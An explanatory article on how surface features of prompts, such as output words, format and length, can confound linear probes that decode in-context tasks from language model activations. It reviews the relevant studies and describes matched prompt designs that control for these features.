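# Surface-feature confounds in decoding in-context tasks from language model activations

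## What it means to decode a task from activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given a few worked examples of a task in its prompt, it can often infer the task and apply it to a new case without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). This is called in-context learning. To find where in the network the task is represented, researchers often train a small classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt, and check whether the classifier can identify which task the prompt showed. If it can, they have decoded the task. But prompts for different tasks also differ in simpler ways, such as their wording, and a classifier will use any difference that helps it tell the tasks apart.

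### From a prompt to an activation

Here is a prompt with three worked examples:

```
France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Egypt → Cairo
Peru →
```

A capable model continues with "Lima". Each of the first three lines is a demonstration, an input paired with its output, and a prompt with k demonstrations is a k-shot prompt. The last line is the query, an input without an output. The text never mentions capitals, so the model has to infer the relation from the pairs. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) treats this few-shot form as a narrow part of a wider ability that also includes following instructions, playing a role and extrapolating a time series. Most theoretical and mechanistic work has focused on the few-shot form. It suits decoding because a researcher can write hundreds of prompts per task and knows the right label for each one.

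The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. Every layer adds something to the vector at every position. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token as

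$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation, the vector at a given token position after layer $\ell$. The term $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on that position alone, and each $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of one attention head. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

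The prompt above ends with an arrow, and a prompt about antonyms or plurals could end with the same arrow. The arrow's vector starts out the same in all of them, so any difference between tasks that appears at the arrow in later layers must have come through attention from the earlier text. Attention may have carried something like "name the capital", or only the information that the earlier text is full of countries and cities. Either would make the activation differ from the one in an antonym prompt.

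### Training and scoring a probe

The classifier in such a study is called a probe. To build one, a researcher fixes a list of tasks, writes many prompts for each, runs the model on them and saves the activation at one layer and position along with the task's name. The variable to decode is task identity: which task, out of the fixed list, the prompt demonstrates. Most probes are linear. For each task $k$ the probe has a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$, and its guess for an activation $h$ is the task with the highest score:

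$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \,(w_k \cdot h + b_k)$$

Training adjusts these weights until the right task tends to come out on top. The language model itself stays frozen throughout.

A probe must be tested on prompts that were not used to train it. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and with fewer training examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can fit nearly any labelling, even a random one. Accuracy on the training prompts is therefore almost no evidence that the task can be decoded. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a common setup, training logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on 80% of the data and testing it on the other 20%. The test accuracy is then compared with chance, which is 1/K for K equally frequent tasks.

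In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues trained probes to identify which of 14 simple tasks the open Gemma 3 models had been given. The tasks included antonyms, country capitals and counting the fruit in a short list, and chance accuracy was about 7%. For each layer and token position, they used 100 activations per task and held out a quarter for testing. The probes were almost perfect, even on formatting tokens that are identical across tasks, such as a colon or a line break.

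Li and colleagues concede that differences in vocabulary between tasks may account for part of this. They also found that task identity becomes decodable only once the prompt contains one complete demonstration. This timing is consistent with the model having inferred the task, but it is equally consistent with the probe detecting the output words, which also first appear in the first demonstration. Accuracy stayed high on a subset of tasks that share a vocabulary, which is more informative than the timing.

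### Surface features and confounds

A surface feature is a property of the prompt's text, such as its output words, layout or length, that a reader can pick up without working out how inputs relate to outputs. For example, someone who doesn't know what a capital is could still sort capital prompts from antonym prompts by looking for country names.

*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018 preprint) defines a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the variable to be decoded, and is encoded in the data. One example is a researcher who decodes gender from brain scans to learn about local differences in anatomy. Men have on average about 15% more volume inside the skull, so the decoder may succeed using overall size alone. For language models, the last condition means that a difference between prompts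 can confound a probe only if the activations it reads encode that difference. They very likely encode differences in wording and layout, since predicting text depends on both.

Whether a variable is a confound depends on the research question and the decoder's purpose. A study of how models encode vocabulary would treat the task as the confound. As Snoek and colleagues put it, "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". Somebody building a brain-computer interface mainly wants accurate predictions and can use any information that improves them. Ambiguity about which information the decoder uses becomes a problem when the decoder is supposed to explain something.

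### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists were decoding mental states from brain activity before language models could learn in context. A brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes called voxels. Conventional analysis considers each voxel separately, as Haynes and Rees describe in *Decoding mental states from brain activity in humans*. Multivariate pattern analysis instead uses a classifier to predict the condition, such as the kind of object a person was looking at, from the joint pattern across many voxels.

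The Max Planck Society's *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* (2007) describes an experiment in which people covertly chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, then held that intention in mind until the numbers appeared. Researchers could identify the choice from brain activity during the wait with 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the participants had not yet seen the numbers, the numbers could not have revealed the choice. A few-shot prompt doesn't allow this separation, because the model gets the task only from the text of the demonstrations, which also contains the surface features.

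Representational similarity analysis, a second tool from the same field, needs no classifier. As *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains, researchers describe a brain region or a computational model by a matrix of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. They then compare this matrix with the one a hypothesis predicts.

### An early application to in-context learning

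In *Decoding In-Context Learning*, Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023) applied both tools to two open models, Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B. They built their prompts from shared components, so they could predict which prompts should have similar representations inside the model.

One set had 256 prompts about straight lines. Each prompt listed two to eight points on a line and the x-coordinate of one more, and the model had to supply the y-coordinate. In a sample prompt, the points are (0.86, 22.2), (0.44, 13.8) and (0.63, 17.6), and the last x is 0.49. The line is y = 20x + 5, so the answer is 14.8. The set used 16 lines with 8 different slopes. Two points determine a line, so every point beyond the second counted as an added example.

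Their hypothesis matrix had a 1 wherever two prompts shared a slope and a 0 everywhere else. They correlated it with the matrix of cosine similarities between the prompts' activations, after pooling all of each prompt's token vectors into one by taking the largest value in each dimension. As the number of points grew, the correlation rose in every layer they examined except the first. Averaging the vectors instead gave weaker correlations but the same trend. They also trained logistic-regression probes to predict the slope, with chance at 1 in 8 and accuracy measured over ten random splits of the prompts. Probe accuracy rose with the number of points in every layer except the first, while the models' errors on the missing y shrank.

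This result may mean that the slope is taking shape inside the model, but the probe could also succeed without it. With 256 prompts over 16 lines, each line appears about 16 times, so a random split will usually put the same line in both the training and test sets. A probe could learn the typical y-values of each line without using the slope, and every added point would make that easier. The flat result in the first layer is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the probe reads the digits directly, because the digits are already present there. But later layers could still assemble the digits into magnitudes that the probe reads. The correlation between probe accuracy and the model's performance is weak evidence for either explanation, since extra points help both.

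The second set tested reading comprehension. Ten names and ten activities gave 100 sentences such as "Patricia is reading a book." Each prompt contained two of these sentences, some distracting remarks, a statement that another person "is doing the same thing as" one of the two, and a question about what that person was doing. Three hypothesis matrices compared the prompts. The first matched prompts with the same activity in the answer, the second matched prompts with a question about the same person, and the third combined the two, with a score of a half where only one matched. Adding one worked example raised the agreement with all three matrices in Vicuna, and with the activity and combined matrices in Llama-2.

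A probe for the activity in the answer did worse when the prompt contained two or three of the simple sentences than when it contained one, and the model's own accuracy fell too. Yousefi and colleagues interpret this parallel decline as support for the probe. But a probe that only detected activity words would decline in the same way, because detecting them identifies the answer only when the prompt mentions a single activity.

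They prefer similarity analysis to probes, arguing that a method with nothing to train cannot fit spurious correlations. Having nothing to train does prevent memorisation, but it does not prevent confounds. If prompts with the same slope also contain similar numbers, their activations may be similar because of the numbers. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), a later study of how reasoning models represent puzzles made of coloured grids, tests whether tasks with the same label lie closer together in the activations, and addresses this problem with controls that restrict the comparison by how similar the grids look.

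### Task vectors and function vectors

Two other studies from 2023 looked for an activation that would make the model perform the task. The activations they extracted have since become a standard object of study.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, start from a few-shot prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" and append a dummy query, such as "Plum →". The task vector is the activation at that last arrow after some layer L. They use a dummy query so that the vector cannot depend on the query the model will later answer. They then run the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations and replace the arrow's activation at layer L with the task vector. They choose the L that gives the best accuracy on a development set. Over 18 tasks, this procedure kept roughly 80–90% of the accuracy the models reach with demonstrations, compared with 10–20% for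 the query alone.

The same paper shows that task vectors from different prompts cluster by task. Unlike the overwriting experiment, this is a decoding result, and on its own it has the usual ambiguity. Vectors from prompts about capitals might cluster because all those prompts contain countries.

Todd and colleagues work with attention heads. For each task they record every head's output at the last token and average it over 100 ten-shot prompts. Next they take prompts in which they have shuffled the outputs among the inputs, so that the demonstrations no longer show any consistent relation. They run the model on such a prompt $\tilde{p}$, replace one head's output with its average $\bar{a}_{\ell j}$ from the intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ goes up:

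$$f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Averaging this over prompts and tasks gives a ranking of heads. The shuffled prompts contain the same kinds of words in the same layout, so a head that carried only the information that the answers are cities should gain little from the replacement and rank low. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the top heads, 10 of 448 in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B. Adding a function vector to the activations of a prompt without demonstrations tends to make the model perform the task, though the vector often also encodes the task's output words.

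Neither construct captures every task. Li and colleagues found that task vectors for two counting tasks recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 demonstrations gave. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that the usual task-vector heuristics fail on a formal language of nested brackets, whose long-range structure has no compact summary. Li and colleagues also found that, on most tasks, vectors that could restore the task appeared almost only at the colon just before the answer, while probes could decode task identity from layout tokens throughout the prompt.

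### What a successful probe leaves open

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a perfect probe score can leave open what the probe detects. The researchers gave the open model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, meant to require deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation) respectively. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from only one benchmark, so a probe that recognised the benchmark would get the same score.

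The paper concludes that format drives the whole separation. Its main evidence is that removing from the activations whatever a regression can predict from format features reduces probe accuracy to chance. But one of those features is the name of the benchmark, which in this design is the label itself, so accuracy would have dropped to chance whatever information the probe used. The data therefore cannot show whether the model distinguishes kinds of reasoning.

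If a probe predicts the task, the activations contain information correlated with the task. The claim that the model represents the task is an interpretation of that result. It attributes the probe's accuracy to information about the relation between inputs and outputs, but information about the words, the answer vocabulary, the layout or the length would produce the same accuracy. To support the claim, a researcher has to identify these alternative explanations and rule them out.

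## Listing the surface features that could explain the result

Before training a probe, a researcher can list every way the prompts for one task differ from those for another. Most differences are in the input words, the output words, the prompt format, or length. They reach the activation by different routes, which affects where a probe is likely to detect them.

Suppose a study uses these four tasks, with equally many prompts for each, so that chance accuracy is 25%:

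| Task | Sample demonstration | Inputs | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country to capital | Peru → Lima | Countries | Cities |
| English to French | dog → chien | English words | French words |
| Antonym | hot → cold | English words | English words |
| Synonym | big → large | English words | English words |

The accuracies worked out for these tasks below are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements.

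### What reaches a shared token

Researchers often read the activation at a token that all the prompts share, such as the final arrow or a colon, so a probe can't use the token's identity to tell the tasks apart. If they read it at the last word of the query instead, a probe could separate countries from adjectives without using the demonstrations.

What attention has copied into the arrow remains. For a token at position $i$, the output of one attention head is

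$$o_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, V h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{ij})}{\sum_{k=0}^{i} \exp(\ell_{ik})}$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation at position $j$, and $V$ is a matrix fixed by training. The head copies the product $V h_j$, called the value, from position $j$. The score $\ell_{ij}$ compares the current token with the key, a second vector computed from $h_j$, and determines how much weight position $j$ gets. The sum can include information unrelated to the task. If the activation at "Lima" encodes that Lima is a city, that the word has a capital letter, or that it comes right after an arrow, a head can pass on any of these.

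Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how several demonstrations combine at a shared final separator, a tab. Working mainly with the open model Gemma 2 2B, they computed a function vector for each full prompt, then blocked attention so that the tab could draw on only one demonstration and the query. A weighted sum of these single-demonstration vectors closely matched the full prompt's vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding the sum to prompts without demonstrations also recovered most of the full vector's effect, so the sum contains something the model can use to perform the task. But a surface feature could accumulate in the same way. If every demonstration has a French output, each one can strengthen a representation of French at the tab.

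An appendix to *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) shows how much information about a choice's text can reach a later token that is identical in every prompt. The researchers trained probes to tell whether the text had a short-term or a long-term orientation. The probes reached 99.2% accuracy at the last token of the choice and still reached about 93% at the line break that ends every prompt. The signal was much weaker at the line break, where the vector computed from the contrast between the two classes had a length of 2.62, compared with 30.30 at the choice token. A probe can use a weak signal as long as it is consistent, so accuracy fell by only about six points.

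### Words in the inputs

In the example, country names appear as inputs in only one task. A rule based on the inputs alone would get every capital prompt right and guess among the other three tasks, where it would be right a third of the time:

$$\frac{1 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac13}{4} = 50\%$$

This accuracy is already twice chance. Testing on countries absent from training would not help much, because a model's activations for country names such as Kenya and Peru have a lot in common, and the probe can rely on those shared features alone.

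*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, by Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), shows how easily the effect of a single word can be mistaken for something more interesting. They gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model got 79.7% of them right. To find out what distinguished the failures, they used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a set of 24,576. The strongest marker of failure was a feature automatically labeled "cryptographic keys", which was about 56 times as active on failed sentences as on successful ones.

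The feature was detecting the phrase "the keys", which named one of the eight objects that John might hand over. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with keys, and on only 19 of the other 255. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature, accuracy on the keys sentences didn't recover (it went from 6.7% to 4.4%), so the feature correlated with failure but didn't cause it. A linear classifier on the raw activations predicted failure about as well as the 100 best features together, and it could have relied on the same phrase.

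They averaged the features over the last three tokens, which probably made this easier, because in a sentence that ends "gave the keys to", one of those tokens is "keys". Using only the features at the final "to" would have excluded those at "keys", though attention could still have copied the word to that position.

### Label vocabulary

Output words often separate tasks better than input words do. In the example, a city means the capital task and a French word means the translation task. English outputs leave a choice between antonym and synonym, where the rule has to guess:

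$$\frac{1 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12}{4} = 75\%$$

A probe with 75% accuracy on these tasks could therefore be recognising only output words, even though its score is three times chance. A score of 80% would leave only five points to be explained by anything beyond this crude rule. A probe that relies on output words should confuse antonyms with synonyms and make hardly any other mistakes, so its accuracy on that pair, where chance is 50%, is a much better test than its overall accuracy. A finer rule could still do better than guessing on that pair, since many antonyms begin with "un-" or "in-". A researcher can measure how much better by training a classifier on the text alone.

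Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how label information reaches the final arrow in a prompt. Their prompts contained up to twelve sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label. The labels were often invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, so the model could learn their meaning only from the prompt. In three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, they found that the activation at each label token holds both the label's identity and the class of the sentence before it, which about twenty attention heads in the middle layers copy in. At the final arrow, about ninety heads in later layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. The label tokens thus work like a lookup table from sentence class to label.

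The evidence comes from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Gao and Gao ran the model on one prompt while replacing selected activations with those from the other, and measured the change in the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The logarithms are natural, so a margin of 2 means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one. Exchanging the two labels throughout the prompt changed the margin by 7.18 in Qwen3-4B. Replacing only the values at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29 of 36, produced 86% of that change. On a shorter set of prompts, swapping one sentence for a sentence of the opposite class changed the margin by 2.87, and most of that change came through the keys. Swapping it for a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08.

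So much of what attention carries to the arrow is label identity. If one task used the labels "foo" and "bar" and another used "quil" and "zorp", a probe at the arrow could very likely tell them apart from the labels alone, even if both tasks sorted sentences by the same criterion. Gao and Gao also found a signal at the arrow for whether any label has appeared more than once, and about two dozen heads that work against the most recent label. The repetition signal might be enough to separate classification tasks from open-ended ones, because a sentiment task reuses the same two labels, while each output in the capital task is usually new. Gao and Gao studied only sentence labelling, so it is unknown whether the signal takes the same form in the capital task.

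Demonstrated labels also have a strong hold on what models produce. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight descriptions of animals, each followed by one of five nonsense words, and then a description of a dog. Across four models, the five nonsense words together received 42–67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that a model treats the demonstrated labels as an exhaustive list of possible answers. This seems too strong for ordinary labels. In another of Liu's experiments, the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", and two of the three models still gave "dog" a probability of 35% and 41%. (Models also copy the template of longer labels, such as "very positive".)

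Demonstrated labels can confound a probe simply by attracting much of the model's output probability. If the model assigns high probability to cities in one prompt and to French words in another, its last-layer activations at the final token must differ, because they determine the output probabilities. Whenever the model does the task reasonably well, these activations therefore contain information about the output vocabulary that a probe can use.

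Earlier layers may be less dominated by labels. Liu also tested prompts where every demonstration had the label "cat" and the query described a dog. When Liu converted the intermediate activations of Llama-3.2-1B directly into word probabilities, "dog" was more probable than "cat" almost every time at layers 9 to 11 (of 16), but by layer 14 "cat" was more probable every time. Label information is also available in early layers, at the label tokens, so using an early layer doesn't guarantee that a decoder avoids this confound.

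### Prompt format

Format covers the separators, field names, capitalisation and numbering in a prompt. Formats often differ by accident when researchers take their tasks from different datasets, as with the three reasoning benchmarks that Sahoo and colleagues used. Suppose the antonyms in the four-task example came from a file that uses colons and the synonyms from one that uses arrows. A rule based on output words and separators would then score 100% without using the relation between any input and its output.

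Format can affect the activation directly if the probe reads it at a separator token that differs between tasks. It can also affect the activation through attention to separators and field names earlier in the prompt. Finally, format can change the tokens themselves, because the tokenizer may split a word differently depending on whether a space comes before it.

Model activations strongly encode prompt format. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote the same prompts in ten formats, varying details such as the punctuation after a field name or whether the name was in capitals. For each of 31 tasks, they ran 1,000 items through LLaMA-2-7B in every format and saved the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt. They reduced each activation from 4,096 dimensions to 100 principal components, the directions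 along which the activations vary most, and trained a classifier to identify the format. It was at least 98% accurate on every task, with chance at 10%. They kept the demonstrations and their order fixed, so the classifier could not use the prompts' content to identify the format.

This result is only limited evidence about a linear probe at a shared token, for two reasons. The classifier was built from decision trees, so it could use nonlinear patterns. Also, some formats end in a colon and others in a different character, so the classifier may have recognised the last token itself, without using anything attention had copied there. Still, the signal is more than faint, since it survives in 100 of 4,096 dimensions chosen only for how much the activations vary along them.

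Format also affects whether the model can do the task. In one case from the same study, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. So if two tasks differ in format, a probe may be distinguishing prompts the model handles well from prompts it handles badly.

### Length

Length includes the number of demonstrations, the number of tokens in each answer, and the position of the token that the probe reads. These are hard to separate because adding demonstrations or lengthening answers moves the final arrow later in the prompt. Tasks can differ in length even when every demonstration is a pair of single words, because a French word may take more tokens than a common English one.

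Many current models encode position with RoPE, a method in which the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them and not on where they are in the text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, identified two ways in which absolute position still affects these models. First, the denominator in the formula for $\alpha_{ij}$ above has $i + 1$ terms, so the weights depend on the token's position even if the scores don't. The second runs through the activations, and Ruscio and colleagues trace it to the first token, which can attend only to itself and so gives later tokens a fixed reference point. In the three model families they tested, the effect on attention was concentrated in the first five positions and small beyond the first 25, so it matters for prompts with no demonstrations or only one,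 but usually not much at the final arrow of a ten-shot prompt.

But models can track length in other ways. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens on the current line, and after the first layer a linear probe could predict the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. In a few-shot prompt with one demonstration per line, that count at the final arrow is essentially the length of the query. If the model counts as precisely when lines have no fixed width, a probe could use the count to distinguish a task with long inputs from one with short inputs.

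*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for whole responses in a smaller experiment. A linear probe could predict the length of a finished response from the activations at its last token, from layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct onwards, though the probe was fitted on only 100 responses.

A probe may also be able to predict the length of an answer before the model starts writing it. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt to predict how many tokens the response would have. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school maths problems, the average error was 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median. They also fitted a regression that used only the prompt's length and words, without activations. Its error was 50.5 tokens, so surface features of the prompt accounted for half of the probe's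 improvement. When the task was to count down from a given number, the probe's error fell to about 5 tokens, against 150 for the median. A probe could easily use the expected answer length to separate tasks with short answers from tasks that need paragraphs of working. It is much less clear whether it could separate one-token answers from two-token answers, because the errors here are far larger than that difference.

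The number of demonstrations also affects the model's activations. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed fruit names on a grid and showed models a random walk across it, written as a list of fruits. The model then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Each demonstration was a complete problem of this kind, with its own arrangement of fruits. They varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 32 while keeping the final problem fixed, and trained probes to recover which fruits in that problem were neighbours.

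The probes worked about equally well at every number of demonstrations when training and testing used the same number. Probes trained with demonstrations failed on prompts without any, and in general accuracy fell as the gap between the training and testing numbers grew. Changing the number of demonstrations before the same final problem systematically shifted its activations in a direction nearly perpendicular to the ones that encoded the grid. The demonstrations were long, with walks of 48 to 80 steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of the prompt's total length.

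The separation between tasks may also change with the number of demonstrations. In *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025), the task vectors of Pythia-2.8B for three tasks about ordering and divisibility formed distinct clusters with up to 30 demonstrations and gradually merged as the number rose to 100. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which distort distances.

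The number of demonstrations can cause both false positives and false negatives in task decoding. If antonym prompts have five demonstrations and synonym prompts have ten, a probe may separate them by that difference alone. If a probe trained on five-shot prompts fails on ten-shot prompts, the activations may still contain the task information in a direction that the probe did not learn.

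## Writing prompts in which only the task differs

A probe can't use a surface feature to tell tasks apart if that feature is equally common in every task's prompts. A matched design is a set of prompts that holds chosen surface features equal across tasks. Capitals, French translations and antonyms can't be matched this way, because the answers have to be cities for the first task and French words for the second. The first step is therefore to choose tasks whose prompts can be matched.

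### Building the set

1. Pick tasks that accept the same inputs, and put a word in the pool only if every task has an answer for it. "Hot" can go into a pool for antonyms and synonyms, but "purple" can't, because it has no antonym.
2. Make the answers come from one pool too, with each word serving as an answer equally often in each task. With the pool "big", "large", "small" and "little", the synonym task pairs big with large and small with little, while the antonym task pairs big with small and large with little. Every word is then an input once and an output once in both tasks. A real pool should be much larger. If the only possible answers were the twelve months, for instance, a vector that just made month names more likely would already look partly successful.
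3. Use the same number of demonstrations everywhere, and count the tokens with the tokenizer of the model under study. Two words with the same number of letters may have different numbers of tokens.
4. End the prompts for all tasks with the same queries. Otherwise a probe that reads any token after the query can use the query's words.
5. Write every task in every format, with equal numbers of prompts in each combination. This is a factorial design. Two tasks and three formats give six combinations, and knowing the separator then tells a probe nothing about the task. A single format would also remove the confound, but the result would hold only for that format, and the researcher could not train a probe on one format and test it on another.

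Crossing also helps with features that a task can't do without. A French answer is part of what makes English-to-French translation the task it is, but a researcher can add tasks so that language and relation vary independently:

| | English answer | French answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same meaning | big → large | big → grand |
| Opposite meaning | big → small | big → petit |

If all four combinations are equally common, the language of the answer doesn't help a probe predict the relation (same or opposite). The probe then supports a narrower claim, about the relation and not translation as a whole.

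### First word against last word

Tasks that copy words from a list are the easiest to match. Suppose one task is to repeat the first word of a list and the other is to repeat the last. A first-word prompt with two demonstrations might be:

```
lamp, river, spoon → lamp
cloud, brick, tiger → cloud
glove, candle, fox →
```

The last-word prompt on the same lists is:

```
lamp, river, spoon → spoon
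cloud, brick, tiger → tiger
glove, candle, fox →
```

The model should continue with "glove" in the first case and "fox" in the second. The two prompts have the same lists, arrows, query and number of words, but they differ in which word appears twice, "lamp" in one and "spoon" in the other. If the same lists recur across the data, a probe could learn that a second "lamp" indicates the first-word task.

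To prevent this, the researcher adds a copy of each prompt with all its lists reversed. For the first demonstration, that gives four versions:

| Demonstration | Task | lamp | river | spoon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lamp, river, spoon → lamp | First word | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| lamp, river, spoon → spoon | Last word | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| spoon, river, lamp → spoon | First word | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| spoon, river, lamp → lamp | Last word | 2 | 1 | 1 |

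Each set of counts now occurs once under each task, so a classifier that sees only word counts can't do better than 50% accuracy. The same is true of the answer words and of the word the model is about to produce after the query.

All four versions have to be in the same set, either training or test. If the first row is in the training set and the fourth in the test set, a classifier that has memorised "two lamps means first word" will get the test prompt wrong, and accuracy can fall below chance.

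Filtering can also undo the balance. Researchers often keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, work out what happens when a word is equally common under two labels and someone then rejects a fraction $r$ of the examples that pair it with one of them. Among the remaining examples with that word, the other label has a share of

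$$\frac{1}{2 - r}$$

Suppose the model fails on 40% of the last-word prompts that contain "river" and on none of the first-word prompts that contain it. Once the failures are filtered out, 62.5% of the remaining prompts with "river" are first-word prompts. Dropping all four versions of a prompt whenever the model fails on any one of them prevents this imbalance. Writing more prompts doesn't help, because the filter removes the same share of them.

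Gardner and colleagues also give a simple check that a researcher can run on the finished prompts. If a word occurs $n$ times, and a share $\hat{p}$ of those occurrences belongs to one of two equally common tasks, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{0.5/\sqrt{n}}$$

A word that occurs 500 times, 60% of them in first-word prompts, has a z-score of about 4.5. This exceeds the threshold of roughly 4.3 for a pool of 1,000 words, using a 1% significance level and a Bonferroni correction (which divides the level by the number of tests). The check assumes that occurrences are independent, which isn't quite true when one list appears in several prompts. A probe can also combine many imbalances that are each too small for the check to flag.

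### What still separates the two tasks

One line of code could still sort these prompts perfectly by checking whether the words on either side of the arrow are the same. If they are, the task is last-word.

A related difference is how far back the answer word occurs. Suppose each word, comma and arrow is one token, a list has $n$ words, and $f$ tokens of filler stand between the list and the arrow. The distance from the answer back to its earlier occurrence is

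$$d_{\text{last}} = f + 2, \qquad d_{\text{first}} = f + 2n$$

With three words and no filler, the distances are 2 and 6. A probe might therefore be detecting that the model attended to nearby words rather than detecting the task "choose the last word".

Varying the amount of filler weakens this explanation. If half the prompts have no filler and half have four filler tokens, the distance is 2 or 6 in the last-word task and 6 or 10 in the first-word task. A distance of 6 no longer identifies the task, so a rule based on distance alone would score 75% instead of 100%.

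The distances can't be matched completely without introducing another confound. A researcher could make every distance 6 by using filler only in the last-word prompts, but then the filler would identify the task. If both tasks have the same mix of list lengths and filler, their average distances differ by $2(\bar{n} - 1)$, where $\bar{n}$ is the average list length. This difference is zero only for one-word lists, where the first word is also the last and the two tasks are the same.

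A model computes its activations from the prompt, so every successful probe depends on some difference in the prompts the tasks produce. If two tasks produced exactly the same prompts equally often, no probe at any layer could tell them apart. Matching prompts across tasks lets the researcher choose which differences remain.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, make the same point with the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The two inputs together determine the output, though neither predicts it alone. Balancing the pairs as well, by adding examples in which each pair has the opposite output, leaves nothing to learn.

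The list example has this structure. Neither the list order (original or reversed) nor the answer word ("lamp" or "spoon") predicts the task on its own, but together they determine it. Balancing the combinations too would require adding "lamp, river, spoon → lamp" to the data with the incorrect label "last word".

Schwartz and Stanovsky were writing about datasets for training language systems, but the XOR argument applies unchanged to probes. They also argue that removing every simple correlation is undesirable, because a language system needs default assumptions, such as who is currently president. This objection matters little for probes, which are only measuring instruments and don't need such defaults.

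### Where surface features end and the task begins

If the prompts must differ in some way, researchers can still disagree about which differences count as part of the task. One answer is to exclude single features. Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding, any correlation between one simple feature and the label is spurious, because meaning comes from how features combine. Even "amazing" shouldn't predict a positive review by itself, since it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. On this view, the four-version design needs no further controls once the word counts balance, and whatever the probe still finds belongs to the task.

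A researcher can apply this rule mechanically, without a theory of the task, but combinations of words can be as shallow as single words. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a small training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, yet a system can memorise the four phrases and then misread "not very good". A word repeated on both sides of an arrow is also a combination, and a string comparison can find it. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of what counts as a simple feature is "somewhat arbitrary".

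Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes features by whether changing them would change the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" does not change the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it, so the correlation with "pizza" is the one to remove.

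This criterion gives fairly clear results for the list tasks. Replacing "lamp" with "chair" throughout a prompt or replacing the arrows with colons doesn't change the task. Adding filler changes the distance but not the task, so distance is a surface feature even though it can't be fully matched. Changing which position the answer comes from does change the task.

Eisenstein also shows that a feature can be perfectly balanced across labels and still affect the label. For example, the answer word in the four-version design predicts nothing on its own, but changing it from "lamp" to "spoon" after an unchanged list turns a first-word demonstration into a last-word one.

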